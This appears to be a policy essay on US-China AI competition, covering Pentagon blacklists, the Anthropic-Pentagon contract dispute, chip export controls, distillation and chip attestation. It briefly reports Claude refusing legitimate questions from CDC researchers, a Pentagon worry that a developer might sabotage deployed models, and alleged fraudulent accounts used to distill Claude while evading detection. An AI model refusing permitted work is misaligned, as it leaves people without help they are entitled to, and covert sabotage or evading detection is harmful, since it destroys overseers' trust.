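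The Pentagon said it added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its blacklist of Chinese military companies because they were affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the designation does not depend on direct ties to the armed forces. The case against Unitree was that it had knowingly accepted government help through an official designation as a highly innovative smaller company. These reasons show links to the state, but the ministry oversees industry and technology in general, so a company's links to it are weak evidence that the company supplies the PLA.

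The Financial Times had reported a more specific accusation in November 2025, when a White House memo claimed that Alibaba was helping the Chinese military target the United States. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba denied it. If true, it would be much stronger evidence than the ministry affiliation, but outsiders have not seen the intelligence behind it and so cannot judge it.

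WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026) quotes Alibaba's statement that it is neither a Chinese military company nor "part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Alibaba threatened to sue, and Baidu called the suggestion that it is a military company "entirely baseless".

Companies have challenged the Pentagon before, with mixed results. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the designation of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the list. The Pentagon had relied on the company's investments in AI and fast mobile networks, and on a state award to its founder that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. The Pentagon then removed Xiaomi from the list. Kot notes that some analysts suspect it gave up such cases to avoid revealing classified evidence. In 2025, however, a judge upheld the designation of Hesai, which makes laser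 sensors for cars. A company can win if the Pentagon's evidence is weak enough, but the legal definition is so broad that a company may meet it without making anything specifically for the armed forces.

### How much fusion has achieved

In their 2021 report *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed the idea that fusion had already erased the line between Chinese companies and the military. They saw the strategy as an attempt to fix a weakness, the long separation between China's arms makers and its more inventive private companies. They thought fusion was still more of an aspiration than an accomplishment. Official Chinese figures support their view, showing that fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016.

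CSET's newer data are partly consistent with this view. Private companies now win many AI contracts, but the old defence organisations are still the biggest individual suppliers. The venture capital study counted 1.4 million AI-related firms, roughly 900 for each of the 1,560 contract winners. This comparison is crude because the count of winners includes universities, the count of firms includes many tiny ones, and neither captures secret work. Even so, most Chinese AI firms have no publicly known contract with the PLA.

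Beijing presents fusion as a way to develop the economy and national defence together, and Chinese officials have called it normal international practice. When the Pentagon updated its list in June, the Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of discriminating against Chinese companies. It said the companies obey the laws of the countries where they do business.

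The comparison with other countries is partly fair. Chinese planners studied the American defence industry closely when they designed fusion, and scholars whom Kot cites find that public and private institutions are more mixed in American defence innovation than in China's. But the embassy's statement does not address whether a particular company works for the PLA, and a company can obey American law in the United States while supplying the PLA in China.

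### Whether the power to compel makes a company military

American suspicion often rests on the inference that a Chinese company's AI is military because the state could compel the company to cooperate. The state could probably compel every large company in China, so this fact cannot help anyone tell which ones supply the PLA. What the state might force a company to do in a crisis also doesn't show what the company does now.

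To judge whether a company currently supplies the military, an observer can look for contracts, joint laboratories, staff who work on military projects, or products designed to military specifications. A company whose accounts and customer records show only civilian sales is less likely to be a supplier, although secret work might not appear in them. If a company turned down a military contract and went unpunished, that would also be informative, but neither the company nor the government would have much reason to publicise it.

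No such evidence could show that the state could not compel the company later. A Chinese court might protect a company that refused a military order, but the government could change the law, as it did this year. Members of Congress who questioned Huawei in 2012 and TikTok in 2023 wanted assurance that Beijing could not use the companies, and Kot observes that no answer seemed to satisfy them. If the possibility of compulsion is enough to classify a company as military, the company can do nothing to change that classification.

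That possibility still matters for military planning because it adds to China's latent power. How much it matters depends on what the state would gain and how fast. Taking over a cloud company's data centres could quickly give the PLA a lot of computing power, but engineers might need years to adapt the same company's shopping software for battle. Compulsion hardly matters for a downloadable model, because the PLA can use it without the developer's cooperation.

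Claims about fusion as a whole are easier to test. If fusion works as well as its strongest critics fear, private companies should win a growing share of important contracts, and their products should reach military units faster than those of traditional suppliers. If private companies' contracts stay small and traditional suppliers keep the most important work, that would be evidence against the critics' view. The PLA's published contract notices are among the few sources that could show which is happening. But American restrictions give suppliers a reason to hide their contracts, and if the notices disappeared, companies with no military contracts would find it even harder to prove they have none.

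## American AI companies' move into defence work since 2024

Beijing has to judge American AI companies on much the same kinds of evidence that Washington uses to judge Alibaba or DeepSeek. At the start of 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all had public rules against some or all military uses of their AI. By July 2025 all three had relaxed those rules, and the Pentagon had awarded four developers agreements worth up to $200 million each. In 2026 Anthropic, one of the four, fought the Pentagon in court over two uses of its AI that it would not allow.

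### From prohibition to contracts

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company rewrote it. The new version dropped those words but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

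Meta's licence for Llama ruled out military use, but on 4 November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. It argued that the United States would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported on the military chatbot that Chinese researchers had built on Llama. The exception mattered mainly to American agencies, because they had to respect the licence.

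Anthropic announced on 7 November that it would supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon and the defence software company Palantir. In December, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, on systems that detect and respond to attacking drones. OpenAI and Anduril presented this work as defensive, but according to The Washington Post, some OpenAI employees objected that it was still a military use of AI. Jervis's example of the anti-aircraft missiles that covered Egypt's attack in 1973 supports their point.

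In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Maven. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

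The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in June and July. They were small compared with the companies' civilian business. Anthropic's was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, give the company's annual revenue rate in February 2026 as $14 billion. At that rate, the agreement would account for at most about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

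### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down. Since March 2025, national security agencies had used Claude Gov, a set of models with fewer restrictions than Anthropic's commercial ones. Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the bans by technical means.

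In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then extended this condition to all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

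Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

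Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

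The Pentagon mainly argues that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation.

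Many people in the industry took Anthropic's side. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the penalties would discourage open discussion among the people who best understood how AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from OpenAI and Google employees, retired officers and 149 former judges in a parallel case. A later group of supporters, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

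### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation made under the first law in March and struck it down on 27 August. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before using it.

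Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security three days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The California court concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it.

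The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model. Anthropic later fixed the problem. The dissenting judge thought this law also required a malicious motive.

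On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

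Michael repeated the accusation on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying the company's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

### A ban with exceptions

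The military found it hard to stop using Claude. In mid-July the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, Hindustan Times reports, the Air Force told them they did not have to do so immediately, although the outcome of the litigation could change that.

The Pentagon announced in October that it no longer used Anthropic's tools. La Nación's *Es oficial*, which relays BBC reporting, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Claude was in use until the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Removing Claude took more than seven months, whereas Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had wanted new models in service within 30 days of release. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, attributed the delay to Claude's place inside Maven, a Pentagon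 AI system.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, kept using Anthropic's most capable models for hacking. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But in August the agency was still testing versions of Mythos with special permission. A former senior official told The New York Times that giving up Mythos completely would be like "unilateral disarmament".

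Anthropic was not necessarily being inconsistent, since its terms had always allowed offensive cyber operations. The government's exception for the NSA's hacking operations is harder to explain if officials believed that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models. It makes more sense if the agency judged Mythos too useful to lose and thought it could manage the risk.

### How American AI looks from Beijing

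Chinese suspicion of American technology companies is much older than these contracts. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence collected data from internet companies, the state-run magazine China Economic Weekly called eight American firms, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, "guardian warriors" that had penetrated China's networks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, made for the Chinese market, contained back doors. Nvidia said they did not.

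Chinese strategists have also drawn military lessons from civilian AI. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania describes how AlphaGo impressed the PLA by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Military writers took the match as evidence that AI could handle the kind of complex strategy that war requires. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, whose founders had reportedly made Google promise not to use their technology for military purposes. The PLA was interested in what the technology could do, regardless of the company's intentions.

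Beijing treats the transfer of civilian AI as sensitive too. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents for office work and research. *Why national security*, a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, argues that commercial competition cannot explain the decision. This is an outsider's interpretation, and the decision shows more about what Beijing wants to keep than about how it sees Meta.

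American companies and officials have now announced many military uses of AI, so a Chinese analyst can be sure that they exist. It is much harder to tell what share of American AI use is military. That share looks tiny when measured by Anthropic's revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of military importance. Running a model inside Maven may cost little compared with serving millions of office workers, and still affect which targets American forces strike.

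Examining the model would not settle the question either. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares AI with two Soviet missiles that shared a first stage. A treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. A model's parameters give no comparable sign of who will use it or for what. In the Washington case, the Pentagon argued that it could not be sure how Claude would behave, even though it had tested Claude and used it in operations. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

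The lawsuits made public which military uses Anthropic allowed, what it could see of those uses, and how the Pentagon tested its models. These disclosures are more credible than a press release because the opposing side could dispute them in court. However, they concern the terms of the contract and reveal little about particular operations.

### Whether the quarrel makes American AI look more civilian

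Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that the company does not simply follow the Pentagon's orders. It risked far more than its $200 million agreement by refusing. It told the California court that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A Chinese analyst who assumed that every American developer would do whatever Washington asked should revise that view. A later section considers the theory of costly signals.

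But Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would do little to reassure China. The surveillance ban protects Americans, and the terms allowed the government to use Claude for foreign intelligence and to attack foreign networks. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons largely because current models are unreliable, so its objection might weaken as models improve. The company also stopped serving firms under Chinese control in September 2025, citing national security. Beijing could reasonably see Anthropic as an independent company that broadly sides with the United States in the rivalry.

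The government's reaction probably matters more to Beijing than the company's refusal. Senior officials insisted on using AI for any lawful purpose, punished a company that asked for two exceptions, and quickly found other suppliers. The dispute therefore makes American AI as a whole look more military, even though that company looks more independent.

### How each government can direct its companies

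Both governments have legal means of getting help from companies that would rather not give it:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency powers over industry** | Priority for defence orders under the Defense Production Act | Requisition or expropriation under the National Defence Mobilisation Law |
| **Help with intelligence** | Agencies can order communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages, under a special court's supervision. | Organisations and citizens have a general duty to support intelligence work. |
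| **Ordinary pressure** | Contracts, exclusion from procurement, export controls | Party cells, golden shares, regulators, subsidies |
| **Ways to resist** | Companies can sue, usually in public, but surveillance cases are mostly secret. | Companies have little legal room to refuse. |

The American government used or threatened several of these powers against Anthropic within five months. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the act could force a developer to drop its limits. On 12 June, according to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then switched off both models for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Foreign businesses learned from this that Washington could interrupt a civilian AI service with almost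 no notice.

American companies have better means of resisting. Anthropic criticised the president's decision, won in one court, lost in another and still sold shares to the public. But such disputes can be secret in the United States too. In 2008 Yahoo lost a secret court challenge to orders to hand over users' communications, and the public did not learn of its role until 2013. A Chinese official could cite that case to argue that American companies may be coerced even when no coercion is visible.

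The right to refuse also restrains a government less when it has many suppliers. Suppose the Pentagon can ask nine capable developers to do a job, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is still about 61 per cent. If each has only a 50 per cent chance of refusing, that chance rises to 99.8 per cent. Washington may therefore seldom need to compel an AI company. A Chinese planner who wants to know what American forces can obtain would therefore learn more from the willingness of the most cooperative capable developer than from Anthropic's refusal.

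## Why export controls struggle to define military AI

Officials have to write down what an export control restricts so that companies know which sales need a government licence. An *item control* covers a listed product, such as a machine tool above a certain precision, whoever buys it. An *end-user control* covers particular buyers, such as a missile factory, even when they order ordinary goods. An *end-use control* covers a purpose, such as building missiles, and usually depends on what the exporter knows or ought to know about the buyer's plans.

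### Lists, customers and purposes

Item controls work well for products with a measurable military feature. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 puts a similar dual-use list into law. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* found in 2024 that neither list explicitly included advanced AI models. Both cover software made for developing weapons but exempt software generally available to the public. A program written to design warheads would therefore need an export licence, but a general model that anyone can download would not, even if it could help with the same work.

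An end-user control avoids the question of what a product is for, but the exporter has to know who will use it. The buyer of AI chips is often a data centre that rents processing power to many customers, and those customers can change the week after delivery. A restricted company can also buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, extended the limits on blacklisted companies to firms they own. It suspended that change two months later. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the US agreed to the suspension in exchange for China suspending its limits on rare earth exports.

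End-use controls depend on what a product will be used for. An EU company needs permission to export a product, even one that is not on the control list, if the authorities tell it that the product may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. EU rules define military use mainly as building something into military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. That definition fits an engine part better than an AI model that summarises intercepted phone calls, because the model may not be part of such equipment or used to make or maintain it.

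In May 2025, American regulators warned that supplying advanced chips might require a licence if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train a model for a Chinese customer's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a supplier would seldom know how a customer planned to use the model. One that reads satellite photographs may be for forecasting harvests, and a customer who wants it for military intelligence has no reason to say so.

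### What the chip threshold measures

Since 2022 the United States has mainly used an item control on chips. The control's central measure is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips usually work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length gives a similar score at either length.

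Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, so its TPP is about 2,400. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a similar figure for the H100, estimating that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

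The threshold is based on a chip's processing power, not its use, so an H100 has the same TPP in a cancer laboratory as in a missile laboratory. TPP also doesn't capture everything that makes a chip useful. How fast a language model answers questions often depends on how quickly the chip can read the model's parameters from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. In April 2025 the American government began requiring licences for the H20 as well, although the chip was well below the threshold. Three months later, the government agreed to grant them.

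### How the American rules changed

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test. It also added a test for performance relative to a chip's size and covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

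Both rules treated the most capable chips as a danger in China, no matter who bought them. By then, according to Kot's account of American policy, officials had largely given up trying to tell civilian buyers from military ones.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. It also created the first American control on model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. The control covered unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. Like TPP, this threshold measured computing rather than purpose, so a model trained on protein structures could have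 crossed it, while a much smaller model built to choose targets would not have.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allies. JD Supra reports that in December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same total processing performance. The H200's possible military uses had not changed, but Nvidia now had faster chips to sell elsewhere.

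The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review, whereas BIS had previously presumed it would refuse a license. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit appears to be based on existing products.

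An exporter must certify that the sale does not break the controls on military users and uses. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers, and the application has to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves. The laboratory can confirm that the chips are as fast as the exporter claims, but it cannot test what a buyer will do with them. BIS depends mostly on what exporters and buyers report about use.

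The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and restricted remote access to chips. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the details. At the start of December the main rules were as follows:

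| What a Chinese company wants | American rule |
|---|---|
| The newest AI chips, shipped to China | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| H200s or similar chips, shipped to China | Case-by-case review, under the January conditions |
| Advanced chips for its own sites abroad | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| Rented computing at a foreign data centre | Licence required for chips at a centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total |
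| An American model's unpublished parameters | No dedicated control |
| An open-weight model | No licence needed |

These rules may not last long. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that Chinese companies might be allowed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them.

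### Open models and rented computing

Export controls do not cover model weights that a developer has published. The rescinded control on weights also exempted published models, because a government cannot license each copy of a file that is already on computers around the world. The exemption for published weights applies to military users too, so the PLA researchers who built a chatbot on Llama needed no export licence to download it.

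Companies that could not buy chips because of the controls could rent access to them instead. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia, and companies in China could apparently use chips there that they could not lawfully import. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports both estimates.

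BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered many of these arrangements because it applied to chips "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban. The companies building the data centres had read the rule too, and the dispute over those three words suggests how hard it is to fit a service into categories written for goods.

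The November restriction is formally an end-use control, but it depends mostly on where customers have their headquarters and how much computing they get. A data centre at the limit of 12 million TPP could perform about 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the limit makes it hard to train a very large model there. Running a finished model takes far less computing. One server with eight H100s can run many large models, and the limit allows more than 90 such servers. Other rules still forbid sales to known military users, but a front company could do a great deal of intelligence analysis with that much computing.

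### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer asks one model, the teacher, many questions and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers did this for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a small version of Llama. The student learned to follow instructions in much the same style as the teacher but did not gain all of its abilities.

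Elbaum points out that even very strict chip controls do not stop the flow of answers from AI models. Each answer may be an ordinary paragraph about chemistry or a few lines of code, and the export lists have no category for a collection of millions of them. The purpose of such a collection is also hard to identify, because a student model trained on it can be as general as the teacher model that produced the answers.

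Elbaum reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests. On 21 July 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose models relied on "theft". The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot, which had just released the open-weight model Kimi K3, had built a system to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the administration was already in a dispute with China over technology, so neither is neutral. But their claims are about specific accounts and requests, which an independent investigator could check if Anthropic shared its logs.

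Distillation is normal, which partly answers these accusations. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that every AI developer uses it, often on its own models, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. DeepSeek's R1, for example, owed its efficiency mainly to a change in its training method. Elbaum gives distillation more credit because he thinks Chinese companies have too little computing power to discover everything for themselves. By his figures, the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. Both could be right if Chinese engineers use distillation to save computing power for developing their own ideas.

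Fedasiuk proposes sanctions on companies that commit large-scale fraud to extract a model's abilities, rather than on distillation itself. Such fraud would be easier to define, because false identities and hidden locations leave evidence. The proposal resembles Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that states limit behaviour instead of capability. But it would protect property more than security, since an army could learn just as much from answers a company had obtained honestly.

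### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Two arms control treaties avoid the weaknesses of lists by defining weapons according to purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

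Chlorine shows the advantage of this approach. Armies have used it to kill, but water companies use it every day, so a total ban would be absurd. The 1993 convention instead allows chlorine for water treatment and prohibits its use as a weapon. The definition also covers weapons made with chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. Novichok nerve agents were not listed when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the weapon was still illegal. Member states added these agents to the lists the following year.

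A definition by purpose is useful only if someone can find out the purpose. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore declare their relevant plants, and international inspectors visit many of them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, although none has ever done so. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members had to trust one another, and the Soviet organisation Biopreparat secretly developed biological weapons for years.

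The same formula, applied to AI, might ban models and chips that have no peaceful justification. It could cover a model trained only to steer drones into moving vehicles. But the treaties' test of quantity would be much less helpful for general systems. Doctors need so little botulinum toxin that a state holding several kilograms could not plausibly claim it was for medicine. A state with 100,000 AI chips, or a million, can say, perhaps truthfully, that its scientists and businesses have work for all of them.

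The negotiators would also have to decide which purposes to forbid. The two conventions each outlaw a whole kind of weapon, but most governments would insist on keeping some military uses of AI, such as logistics, translation and missile defence. Inspectors would then have to tell permitted military uses from forbidden ones, as well as military uses from civilian ones.

### Narrow security measure or economic containment

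American officials presented the 2022 controls as a narrow security measure. The Commerce Department said that China's armed forces used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Kot quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, as denying that the controls were meant to stifle China's modernisation. He also quotes critics who considered the economic damage out of proportion to the military concern. One thought the controls would openly block China from becoming an advanced economic peer.

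Later rules support both interpretations. The January conditions restrict military users, but they also cap sales of each chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers, and forbid exports that would delay American orders. BIS wrote that the conditions were partly meant to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That comparison between countries includes computers used to develop medicines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), written for companies that must follow the rules, describes a long effort to limit China's access to frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes.

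The decision to sell H200s to China may be consistent with economic containment, even though powerful chips could help China's economy. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some officials hoped the sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. Trump gave a version of this argument on 20 November, when he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and warned that without American chips "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). He could have meant to preserve a military lead, a commercial one or both.

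Export controls can plausibly be read as an attempt to limit either China's military or its whole economy when outsiders can't tell civilian AI from military AI. Suppose one government fears only the PLA and another wants to keep all of China poor. If neither can tell which Chinese customers work for the PLA, both have reason to restrict the best chips for the whole country. A Chinese official who sees the restriction therefore learns little about the motive behind it, much as an American analyst who looks at a Chinese data centre learns little about its purpose. An American official who worries about latent power, meaning economic strength that could later be turned to military use, would see little difference between the two motives, because slower Chinese growth would itself be a gain in security.

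China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the United States announced the November rule, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. A week later it extended its suspension of limits on exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. A researcher at the ministry said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and recognised that American agencies had "different practices". Beijing could therefore have acted on an unfriendly interpretation but, at least for the moment, chose not to.

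If a Chinese buyer could prove that its work was civilian, an American government worried only about the PLA would have reason to sell to it, while one trying to hold back China's economy would still refuse. The November rule contains one small exemption for civilian work, covering data centre computing used exclusively to recommend products or content to consumers. That purpose is unusually easy to define because a recommendation system does a single job. The rule has no similar exemption for drug discovery or weather forecasting, and exporters have no reliable way to show that a general-purpose chip does only that work. If chips had a built-in way to prove how they were used, Washington's decision on whether to sell them to a Chinese hospital would reveal more about its aims than any of its rules so far.

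## Certifying what AI chips are used for

A Chinese hospital that wanted restricted American chips could promise to use them only for medicine. To check the promise, American officials would have to look at patients' records and the hospital's own models. Engineers hope to avoid this with *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is or what it has run. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the data.

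### How attestation works

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key at the factory and vouches for the matching public key. The chip signs statements with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip. When the hospital starts its computers, the hardware calculates a short code, called a *hash*, from the software it loads. The hash changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hash and sends it to the outside party, who compares it with the hash of a version both sides have approved.

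*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of Nvidia chips. The main processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report, and the AI chip releases the session keys only after the reports pass. The hardware then protects the model, the questions and the answers, even from the software that manages the rest of the machine.

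Since June 2024, Nvidia has generally offered protection that lets companies use rented computers without exposing their data to the owner, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). A rival state is a harder case because it keeps the chips in its own buildings, and the same survey notes that the protection is not designed to withstand a physical attacker. The chip's signed evidence, called attestation, also depends on trust in the chip's vendor, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Beijing, which questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible back doors, might not accept Nvidia's signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists commercial attestation as a near-term tool, but treats attestation strong enough for treaties as a research problem.

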